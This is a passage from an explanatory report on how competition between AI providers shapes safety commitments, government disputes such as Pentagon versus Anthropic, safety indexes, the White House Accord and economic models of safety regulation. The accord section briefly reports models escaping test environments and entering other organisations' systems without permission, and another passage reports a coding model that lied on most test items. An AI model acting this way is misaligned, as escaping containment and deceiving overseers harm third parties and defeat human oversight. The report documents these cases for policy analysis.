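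Governments can also become dependent on AI providers. Korinek and Vipra thought strict rules might drive foreign providers away from the European Union, which had no leading lab of its own when they wrote. Google and Anthropic had both released models in Europe later than elsewhere. Even if no provider threatens to leave, a government in this position has to consider whether a rule is worth losing the product.

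Providers can also influence rules before they are adopted. In the Axios article *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, said that AI companies had stalled meaningful regulation for years. "It's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place," he said. Having more providers doesn't solve this by itself, because companies that compete for customers may still all oppose regulation.

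### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic shows a customer and a supplier that depended on each other. Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier AI company to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

According to Anthropic's account, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy. In September it insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

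On 27 February 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. In early March, Hegseth formally declared the company a supply chain risk. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove all of Anthropic's products and barred its contractors from using them in work for the department.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In August, a federal judge in California struck down one of the designations. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude so that it couldn't perform national security tasks. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's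 good intentions, but thought the law's application depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

The Pentagon feared dependence on a supplier. The supplier that trains a model decides what the model will refuse to do, and the customer can't easily change that afterwards. The 180-day deadline also suggests that even a customer determined to leave couldn't do so immediately.

Anthropic also depended on the government. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports that the company says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. That is many times the value of the contract, so most of the government's power over Anthropic came from its influence on other customers. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds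 Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

Hours after the Pentagon cut off Claude, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's safety concerns, but critics say its agreement leaves broad room for military use, including surveillance of US citizens. Because the Pentagon had another provider, one supplier's refusal didn't leave it without AI, which is the expected benefit of having several.

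The same fact is bad news for anyone who thinks Anthropic's two limits were right. A limit on surveillance protects people only if every capable provider keeps to it. If five providers were each 80% likely to hold firm, and decided independently, the chance that all five would is about 33%. Anthropic did get some reward for its stand, as Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store download charts in the following days, but that reward came from app users, not from the customer that wanted the limits removed.

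## What providers did when safety was voluntary

No law required Anthropic's two limits on military use. Leading AI providers also wrote most of the safety rules they have followed since 2023. These rules usually appear in a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities a provider tests for and what it does when it finds them. Providers date their frameworks and publish new versions, so anyone can see which promises they changed and often why.

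Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In it, Anthropic made conditional promises. For example, if a model became able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic would have to add stricter safeguards against misuse and theft, or pause if it couldn't do so in time.

### When a rival is less careful

In April 2025 OpenAI added a section to its *Preparedness Framework* on "marginal risk", the danger a model adds to what people can already do with other companies' models. Under the framework, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and doesn't protect it comparably. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other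 developer's, and share information showing that they are stronger.

Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts disagreed about the new version, and that some praised OpenAI for publishing it voluntarily. OpenAI had previously said it wouldn't release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk.

Marginal risk reasoning is sound for one company at a time. Suppose five models could help someone plan a cyberattack. Four refuse 99% of such requests and the fifth refuses half. An attacker who knows this will use the fifth, so weakening one of the other four makes little difference. But each of the four providers can reason this way. Once they have all weakened their safeguards, no single provider can reverse the effect by tightening its own, because the attacker can still use another model.

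OpenAI's conditions stop it from falling below its least careful rival, but that rival can still set the starting point for everyone else. The reasoning also depends on attackers knowing which model is weakest. Some won't, so strong safeguards on the other four models are worth more than the reasoning implies.

Google DeepMind considers rivals' models in its ordinary test of whether a model's misuse risk is acceptable. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the risk added by a release is "likely low" if similarly capable models with few safeguards are already public. OpenAI's safety reviewers also consider other companies' models when they judge whether safeguards are sufficient, so a rival's release can affect a decision even if OpenAI doesn't use its marginal-risk section.

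Anthropic had an escape clause before either of them. Williams and Freund trace its history in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. The 2023 version covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, from October 2024, covered any developer that was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without safeguards equivalent to Anthropic's. In that case Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, and would press the US government to act.

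### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and removed the promise to pause. The policy now separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a collective action problem, like the race to the bottom, as the main reason for changing the policy. If one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation hasn't arisen yet but is likely enough to prepare for. So it changed the policy because of competitive pressure it expected, before that pressure had forced it to choose whether to pause.

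Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons in its announcement that have less to do with rivals. Its danger thresholds turned out to be vague. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high. Laboratory studies would help, but by the time they finish, more powerful models are available. Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic hoped. Finally, one company may be unable to build the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

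Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, as saying that the old policy also created "enormous" pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because finding one could trigger a costly slowdown. He doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result. But any company that runs the test and would lose money from a bad result has the same incentive, which grows when rivals would keep selling during the slowdown.

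Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had. It also promised a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and a public list of safety goals, which it describes as targets and not hard commitments. Some further promises depend on competitors. The first two below concern models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
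- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will match or exceed their protection, and delay if necessary.
- If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay.

The first promise applies only to a clear leader, and only a few points separated the top models in late 2026. The second no longer applies if even one competitor is careless. The promises to delay are therefore weakest in a close race, when, according to the economic models, providers are most tempted to hurry. However, Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

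In Gan's model, by contrast, one lab that slows down alone still makes a catastrophe less likely. But the lab in the model continues its safety research while it waits, and Anthropic expects that a company that fell behind couldn't do the same. The disagreement is largely about whether useful safety research requires being at the frontier.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but became more positive after studying it. They prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise Anthropic wouldn't keep, and they had already thought the company was unlikely to pause. They still worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse. Anthropic continues to set its own goals, judge its own progress and decide what to leave out of its public reports. It must bring in an outside reviewer only when a model is highly capable and the published report omits important information, or when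 the trust that helps oversee the company asks for a review.

Zvi Mowshowitz is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thinks Anthropic is basically giving up on hard commitments and will rely on arguments it finds reasonable.

### Testing times and missing reports

There is little firm evidence on how long providers test. Particle.news' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework to Allow Adjustments Based on Competitor Actions* reports that OpenAI was facing criticism over "compressed safety testing" when it revised its framework in April 2025. It had also just released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reports that the revised framework relies more on automated tests, partly to speed up product development, though OpenAI kept some human testing.

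Less time spent on testing doesn't always mean less care, since an automated test can be both faster and more thorough than a manual one. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened the maximum gap between full assessments from three months to six because the shorter cycle had pushed its teams to test frequently at the expense of quality. The timing of a test may matter more than its length. OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that outside testing of a model "was only completed after some period of broad internal use", so any danger from employees' use of the model, or from the model's own actions inside the company, began before the outside testers finished.

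Gallagher's article for the Midas Project, a watchdog group, describes several cases in which companies appear to have broken or stretched their own rules.

On 12 February 2026 Google released an update to Gemini's "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on a hard reasoning test, where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework requires new safety evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model, which would mean that people used that model for seven days before Google published its evaluation.

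xAI published a full safety framework in August 2025, six months after its own deadline. The framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. One week later, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, arguing that the limit didn't apply to coding models. A later model lied 49% of the time, just under the limit.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. When a model is rated High in any tracked category, OpenAI's safety framework calls for a report on safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model pursuing goals its developer didn't intend. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement to cover only models that can also act independently over long periods. Two outside commentators, Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found no ambiguity. The sentence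 doesn't include that condition, which supports them, but it appears in a table row about long-range autonomy, under the heading "Potential response", so OpenAI's reading has some basis.

All three companies explained these decisions by citing their reading of their own rules or their descriptions of their products, and none blamed a rival. The cases fit the view that competition makes companies hurry, but they are better evidence of what happens when the company that wants to release a model also interprets the rules. Nobody outside the companies had the authority to settle the disputes before release.

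### Grading the companies

The most detailed comparison of providers' safety practices is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose fourth edition appeared in July. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for keeping very advanced AI under control), governance, and information sharing. The institute's staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June and sent every company a survey, to which five replied.

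Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades, each in the areas they knew. They graded against a fixed standard, so every company could in principle get an A. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area and then averaged the six areas, counting an A as 4.0 and a C as 2.0.

| Company | Score | Grade, summer 2026 | Grade, winter 2025 |
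|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | not graded |

Four grades fell and one rose. OpenAI's fall may be due to rounding, since the institute also calls its 2.28 a C+ in some places. Some grades may have moved because, between the editions, the institute added indicators on safety incidents and military work and one new expert joined the panel.

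Existential safety was the weakest area, with a top grade of D+. The experts also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. One expert wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety tests.

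The main objection is that the graders favor one side of the safety debate. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and that several experts on the panel, including Stuart Russell and David Krueger, share its concerns. Some indicators also reflect the institute's outlook. They include whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, and whether it answered the institute's own survey.

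This objection weakens the grades more than the findings. A less worried panel might have given Anthropic a B, and outsiders can't see how much the experts disagreed because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. But anyone can compare the old and new versions of a company's framework. The ranking is also probably more reliable than the letter grades, since a strict panel would grade every company strictly.

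Mistral complained instead that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers add their own safety controls. This is partly fair, because one indicator measures whether a company prevents customers from removing safeguards through further training, which is very hard once they have downloaded the model. But the complaint doesn't explain why Mistral has no published safety framework, since a company can write one whether or not its models are open.

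The index relies on what companies disclose, and the institute acknowledges that it can't verify their claims or always tell poor safety from poor transparency. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, published in October 2023 and May 2024, was an earlier attempt to measure only disclosure.

### Practices that spread

Anthropic hoped its first framework would start a "race to the top", in which companies copy each other's better safety practices. This happened to some extent. By Anthropic's account, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, although Google DeepMind's came out in May 2024, eight months after Anthropic's. Williams and Freund count 11 companies that followed Anthropic. Some of them also built filters much like Anthropic's to block requests about biological weapons. Several governments then wrote laws that require such frameworks.

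Anthropic wasn't the only source of the idea of company safety policies for frontier AI. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the outside evaluator METR, dates the idea to METR's own work in 2023, before any company tried it. METR's proposal, public attention and government pressure may all have mattered as much as a rival's example. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, leading companies promised governments that they would adopt safety frameworks and follow them.

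Other practices are now common among the leading providers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish system cards or model cards, which describe a model's abilities and safety tests. All three also pay people who find flaws and let outsiders test their models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay these outside testers, which makes the testing less independent. But DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral have no published framework.

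The safety practices that spread were mostly ones a company could adopt without falling behind its competitors. Publishing a document takes few resources, and Anthropic says its filters and related safeguards came at a reasonable cost. The leading companies abandoned their promise to pause, which would have set them back far more. Anthropic now promises to match a competitor's better safeguard, but only where the cost is similar.

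### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* links part of the accord's wording to recent accidents. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed that models got out of their test environments, and in Anthropic's case entered other organisations' systems without permission.

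The signatories agreed to four layers of control. The accord had no dates, but on 3 December the companies and the government's AI task force set some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Layer | What each company agreed to | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and stop them from hacking other systems | Publish a timetable by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
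| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing the work |
| Board committee | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and make sure problems are fixed | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

A company that misses one of the accord's deadlines faces no penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories also set no limit on the speed of AI development, as Gan noted, although the heads of several AI companies have said they would support a joint slowdown. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, argued against slowing down, saying that foreign competitors wouldn't do the same.

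The accord comes closer to a common rule than any one company's framework, since six competitors made the same promise on the same day. If they all keep it, hiring an auditor won't put any of them at a disadvantage to the others. But all six are American, and four of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index, including the three Chinese ones, didn't sign.

The accord also lets each company decide what its controls should do. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it creates no common auditor or single testing method, though the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. An auditor will check whether a company's controls are "operating as intended" by that company, so a provider with a strict limit on lying could fail an audit that a provider with no limit would pass. Gallagher similarly argues that auditing in general is worth little if the standards are hollow.

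The government may go further. Kupor told CNBC in October that officials weren't "just going to sit around and wait" for companies to report on themselves. According to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he suggested officials could check compliance and pursue enforcement, and pointed to existing product-liability law.

### What the record can prove

Between 2023 and 2026, leading providers promised to stop if their models became too dangerous, then weakened those promises while rivals were close behind. Anthropic named its rivals as a reason. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". His statement is direct testimony from a decision-maker, which theoretical models can't offer, but it is also convenient for Anthropic because it puts part of the blame on others.

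Over the same years, the US government also turned towards growth and away from regulation. Companies learned that their thresholds were hard to measure and that they could not put some planned safeguards in place. New laws gave them a reason to keep legal duties and voluntary promises in separate documents, as Anthropic and OpenAI now do. During its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, three days before the government moved to cut it off. Any of these could have led a company to rewrite its policy, and every frontier provider has rivals, so there is no provider without competitors to compare them with.

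Gallagher recalls that in July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued that companies would discard their voluntary safety policies "once they become inconvenient". Because they predicted this in advance, it is better evidence than an explanation made afterwards. But their reason was that investors and suppliers of computing power wouldn't tolerate safety promises that reduced returns. A monopolist with impatient investors would face that pressure too, so the prediction is better evidence that the pursuit of profit weakens voluntary promises than that competition does.

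Competition also does not seem to affect every company in the same way. xAI lagged its American rivals in the index, as it had on the Petri alignment scores, and Meta's grade rose while xAI's fell. A company's leaders, owners and reputation probably affect how it responds to its rivals.

The changes also affected companies' promises more than their current safeguards. Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards when it dropped the pause. The frameworks describe what a company says it will do about future models, so they can't show how much danger the weaker promise added.

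Anthropic's new policy could eventually provide a better test. The company has promised that if it pulls clearly ahead with a model that can automate AI research, it will delay until the risk is contained. If it does delay then, after not delaying in a close race, that would be strong evidence that competition had made it less cautious. But Anthropic decides for itself whether it has such a lead, so outsiders may never know whether the condition was met.

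## How a rule that binds every provider changes the rivalry

Providers weakened their voluntary promises partly because a firm that keeps such a promise when its rivals don't loses ground to them. A common rule changes this because a firm that takes more care knows its rivals must do the same. How much the rule changes the rivalry depends on how strict it is, which firms it binds, and whether it governs safety work or the speed of development.

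In the worked example, two firms share a market worth 100. A firm that went fast against a careful rival gained 30 in sales and bore 10 in expected accident costs, so both went fast. Suppose the firms can choose any speed in between, with sales and accidents changing in proportion, and a regulator sets a safety floor halfway between fast and careful. Each firm then goes as fast as the floor allows, because extra speed still brings in three times what it costs the firm. But neither takes customers from the other, since both go at the same speed.

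| Rule | Firm A | Firm B | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 30 | 30 | −60 |
| Both must be at least halfway careful | 40 | 40 | −30 |
| A must be fully careful, B is free | 10 | 70 | −30 |
| Both must be fully careful | 50 | 50 | 0 |

A half-strength rule on both firms gives outsiders the same protection as a full-strength rule on A alone. Compared with no rule, the rule on A alone leaves A 20 worse off and B 40 better off, so A has strong reason to fight it or move where it doesn't apply. The shared rule leaves both firms 10 better off.

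Each firm would still be tempted to break the shared rule in secret, and more so under a stricter floor. Secretly switching to full speed earns a firm 10 under the halfway floor and 20 under the full one.

### A floor on the wrong firm

For many AI products, one company builds a general-purpose model and a specialist company adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) ask which of the two should have to meet a minimum safety standard.

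In their simplest model, the regulator first announces the floors, and the two firms agree how to split the revenue. The model maker then brings the product to some level of safety, and the specialist raises it further or leaves it there. Customers pay more for a safer product. If either firm walks away, both earn nothing. Their profits are:

Model maker: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

Specialist: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

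Here β₀ is the safety level when the model maker hands over the product, and β₁ is the final level. Each unit of safety brings in revenue r, of which the model maker gets a share δ. The cost coefficients c₀ and c₁ multiply the square of the safety each firm adds, so each extra unit costs more than the last.

Suppose that r and both costs are 1 and the firms split the revenue equally. The specialist then adds 0.25 to safety whatever the model maker has done. If the model maker adds less, final safety falls by the same amount, and the model maker loses half that amount in revenue. It therefore adds 0.25 too, and final safety is 0.50.

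Suppose the regulator requires only the specialist to reach a safety level of 0.49. The model maker can then choose to add no safety of its own, because the law will force the specialist to make up the difference. The model maker saves 0.0625 in costs and loses only 0.005 in revenue. The specialist still makes a tiny profit, so it complies, and final safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

The 0.49 floor and the pair of floors in the last row are examples from Laufer and colleagues. The other rows follow from their formulas with the same equal split.

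| Floor | Model maker adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Model maker's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.38 on the specialist | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| 0.49 on the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1 on the specialist | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 on the model maker | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
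| 0.5 on the model maker, 1 on the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A safety floor on the specialist makes the product less safe if it is set between 0.375 and 0.50. The loss is largest near the bottom of that range, at about a quarter of the product's safety. Below 0.375, the model maker earns more by carrying on as before. Above 0.50, the floor raises safety, but the specialist does most of the safety work and the model maker takes the profit. This may be the motive when a model maker lobbies for rules on its customers instead of itself.

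The pair of floors makes the product twice as safe as it would be without a rule and raises both firms' profits by a third. Without a rule, the firms could promise each other the same amounts, but the specialist would gain by breaking its promise. Once the model maker had added 0.50, the specialist would earn 0.313 by adding only 0.25, compared with 0.250 by adding what it promised. The law lets each firm rely on the other to add the required amount.

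The harmful effect also occurs when the firms split revenue unequally. Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both firms get some of the revenue, some weak floor on the specialist lowers final safety. If the two firms choose the split that maximises their joint profit under the 0.49 floor, the model maker's share rises to about 88% and it does half the safety work, but the product's safety still reaches only 0.49.

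They also solved 49,686 versions of a game in which firms invest in both performance and safety. Weak floors that applied mainly to the specialist lowered safety in this game too. Floors of 0.5 and 1 gave the highest combined profit. When only the specialist faced a floor, the model maker tended to spend on performance and leave safety to the specialist.

In Tsoy's model of competing travel agencies, a weak floor never lowers safety. Tsoy says this differs from Laufer and colleagues' result because their model simplifies costs and leaves out competition between specialists and the details of bargaining.

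In Tsoy's model, each unit of safety data costs the same, so a firm adds enough to bring its chatbot to a fixed total, whatever the provider has done. The provider can already leave safety work to its customers, and a weak floor gives it no new opportunity to do so.

In Tsoy's model, the provider negotiates its fee after it has trained the model, so its customers pay less if it has left a lot of safety work undone. In the other model, the firms split the revenue beforehand, and the model maker keeps its share however much the specialist has to spend. A weak floor on specialists is therefore more likely to backfire when a contract fixes the model maker's share in advance.

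Neither result covers a specialist that can switch to another model maker. A specialist under this pressure would look for a supplier that did more of the work, and that would probably weaken the effect.

### Races that need a penalty

A rule can also fail because the race didn't need one. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models teams that race through a series of development steps. Each step earns a little money, and the first team to finish wins a large prize. Safe teams pay for precautions at every step. Unsafe teams skip them and move faster, but risk a setback that wipes out everything they have earned.

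Each team tends to copy others that have earned more, rather than working out the best strategy. Han and colleagues use evolutionary game theory to calculate which behaviour spreads through a population of 100 teams.

When the race is short and the prize dwarfs the income from each step, two conditions decide the outcome:

p > 1 − 1/s and p > 1 − 1/(3s)

Here, s is how many times faster an unsafe team moves, and p is the chance that a team that is always unsafe suffers a setback.

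If every team is unsafe, they all finish s times as fast, but each keeps its earnings only with probability 1 − p. So if s(1 − p) is less than 1, which is the first condition, they would all do better by being safe.

The second condition is stricter because it accounts for safe teams competing against unsafe ones. On average, a safe team wins half the prize against another safe team and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe team wins half against another unsafe team and all of it against a safe one, so its total across the two matchups is three times as large. Unsafe behaviour therefore spreads unless 3s(1 − p) is less than 1.

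If unsafe teams move 1.5 times as fast, the conditions divide races into three groups:

- With a setback risk above 78%, teams settle on safety by themselves, and a rule changes nothing.
- Between 33% and 78%, teams become unsafe although they would all do better if they were safe. At 60%, they earn only 0.6 times what safe teams would, so a rule that made them safe would help them all.
- Below 33%, unsafe teams do better as a group. At 20%, they earn 1.2 times as much, and a rule that forced them to be safe would cost them a sixth of their earnings.

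The model also includes a regulator that may catch an unsafe team at each step and take what the team earned in that step. In one of the short races, unsafe teams still took over at a setback risk of 60%, even though the regulator caught them half the time. Teams earned 4 per step, while the prize for winning the 100-step race was 10,000. A fine based on a company's everyday revenue may have as little effect on a company that expects to dominate the market if it wins.

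The same penalty works much better in a race of a million steps, where everyday income matters more than the prize. In a long race with little danger and a low chance of being caught, teams can be safer than is good for them as a group, and Han and colleagues suggest encouraging more risk-taking in that case. Choi and colleagues similarly find that a firm liable for all the harm it causes would hold back some releases that society would want.

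But this model measures welfare as the teams' average payoff. The boundaries stay the same if a setback also hurts other teams in the race, but the model leaves out harm to people outside the race. At a risk of 20%, the gain from being unsafe disappears if each team's setback does outsiders harm equal to two thirds of what that team stood to win. Unsafe AI models can do far more damage than that, so the range in which a rule does more harm than good is probably narrower for AI than in the model.

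A regulator also couldn't count on behavior changing sharply at a particular level of risk. In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, people who played a similar race behaved almost the same at a risk of 60% as at 90%. Playing Unsafe always earned 1.4 points more per round than playing Safe. The experiment didn't include a fine, but one above 1.4 points per round would have removed the per-round incentive to play Unsafe, though not the incentive to win the 100-point prize.

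### Rules on safety work and rules on speed

The minimum safety standards in these models set how much safety a firm must provide, but firms can still race on anything the rule doesn't cover. In Gan's model of frontier labs, a common rule that covers only safety work leads labs to speed up. One lab's restraint achieves about 27% of what a common rule on speed does.

Better safety research has a similar side effect. If a month of it produced 25% more knowledge and labs kept the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But racing labs would respond by putting more computing power into capability research, so the chance would fall only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tried, faster racing offset 26% to 34% of the reduction in risk.

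By late 2026, limiting the speed of AI development had prominent supporters. Fudenberg and Koh note that Dario Amodei called in September for "pacing the frontier", which meant slowing capability work so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon backed the idea. Over 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back international work on the tools that pacing would need.

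*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) compares six rules a regulator could use to pace development, some of them proposed by the AI Futures Project.

| Rule | What a company must do | What the regulator must be able to see |
|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | Give customers and published safety research minimum shares of its computing power | How the company classifies its computing power, and the published research |
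| Pause, with all computing power for customers | Stop both capability and safety research | That no computing power trains or improves models |
| Pause with safety research | Stop capability research and move its computing power to safety | That capability research has stopped and the freed computing power does safety work |
| Lag on research models | Use only older models, such as those from nine months ago, for capability research | Which model the company's researchers use |
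| Safety floor | Move computing power from customers to safety, leaving capability research alone | How the company classifies its computing power, and the published research |
| Risk ceiling | Keep the monthly chance of catastrophe below a limit | The danger itself, as judged by outside assessors |

The first five rules control how a company uses its computing power. They make the pace of development fairly predictable, but the danger then depends on how well safety research works, which nobody has measured. A risk ceiling instead sets the level of danger and delays development until safety research has caught up.

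A government that fears foreign rivals may want to promise both a ceiling on danger and a limit on delay. In Gan's scenario, without any new safety knowledge, the most advanced model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. New safety knowledge would have to halve the danger nearly six times. Even if a lab used all its computing power for safety research, this would take about 17 months, at 2.9 months per halving.

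Development takes 18 months at full speed, and the scenario allows 12 months of delay, so a lab has 30 months in total. The two promises are compatible only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes. Even that may not be enough, because the lab also needs computing power for development.

Gan's solution is for a lab to do only safety research at first, then follow its original development schedule from a later start. The delay sets the lab back less than it seems to because its computing power doubles every six months. A lab that starts a year late can do the same development with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, leaving the rest for safety work or customers.

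If safety research is only just productive enough for this plan to keep both promises, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, customers lose 4.1% under a version of the plan that starts with 7.5 months of safety research. These figures all come from an illustrative scenario and are most useful for showing what a regulator would have to know before making such promises.

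### What a floor does to prices

Safety rules can make products cheaper, even though they cost money to meet. Uri Ronnen's *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (1991) shows this with a model in which two firms first pay to reach a level of quality and then compete on price.

Without a rule, the firms choose very different levels of quality. One sells a better product to customers who care most about quality, and the other sells a cheaper one to the rest, so they compete less directly and both can charge more. A minimum standard forces the weaker firm to improve. The stronger firm also improves to stay ahead, but by less, so the quality gap shrinks and the firms have to compete harder on price.

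In a simple version, customers' willingness to pay for quality is spread evenly from zero to some maximum, and supplying one more customer costs nothing. If the better product has k times the quality of the weaker one, the weaker product's price per unit of quality, as a share of that maximum, is

(k − 1) ÷ (4k − 1)

The better product costs twice as much per unit of quality as the weaker one. If the standard reduces k from 5 to 3, the weaker product's price per unit of quality falls from 21% to 18% of the maximum, and the share of customers who buy one of the products rises from 79% to 82%. Everyone who buys gets more quality for the money, but the firm with the better product loses profit, so it may oppose a standard that it already meets.

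The effect of a standard depends on how firms compete. Tommaso Valletti (2000) found that a mild standard lowers total welfare if firms choose how much to produce and let the market set the price. A standard that is too strict can also drive out the weaker firm and leave a monopoly.

Ronnen's assumption about costs fits AI well, since the large expense is training the model, before the first sale. His assumption about customers fits less well, because his buyers can see the quality of each product and decide what it is worth to them, while AI customers often can't judge how safe a model is. His analysis also leaves out harm to third parties. Counting that harm would strengthen the case for a standard, as long as the standard raised the kind of quality that protects them.

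### English hospitals under two sets of rules

The theories often disagree, so evidence from a real industry is valuable. England's National Health Service (NHS), which is publicly funded and free to patients, introduced competition between hospitals twice, under different rules each time. Patient safety appears to have declined slightly the first time and improved the second.

In 1991, the government separated the public bodies that paid for hospital care from the hospitals that provided it. Local health authorities and some family doctors bought care on behalf of patients, and hospitals competed for their contracts. The rules required hospitals to charge their average cost, but hospitals still negotiated prices with buyers. Buyers could compare prices much more easily than quality, and the government published no death rates for individual hospitals until 1999.

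In *Does Competition Between Hospitals Improve the Quality of Care?*, Propper, Burgess and Green (2004) studied deaths after heart attacks from 1995 to 1998. They chose heart attacks partly because most patients arrive as emergencies, which makes it harder for hospitals to select healthier ones. They compared hospitals with many competitors within a 30-minute drive to hospitals with few, adjusting for patients' age and sex, the health and poverty of the area, and the type of hospital.

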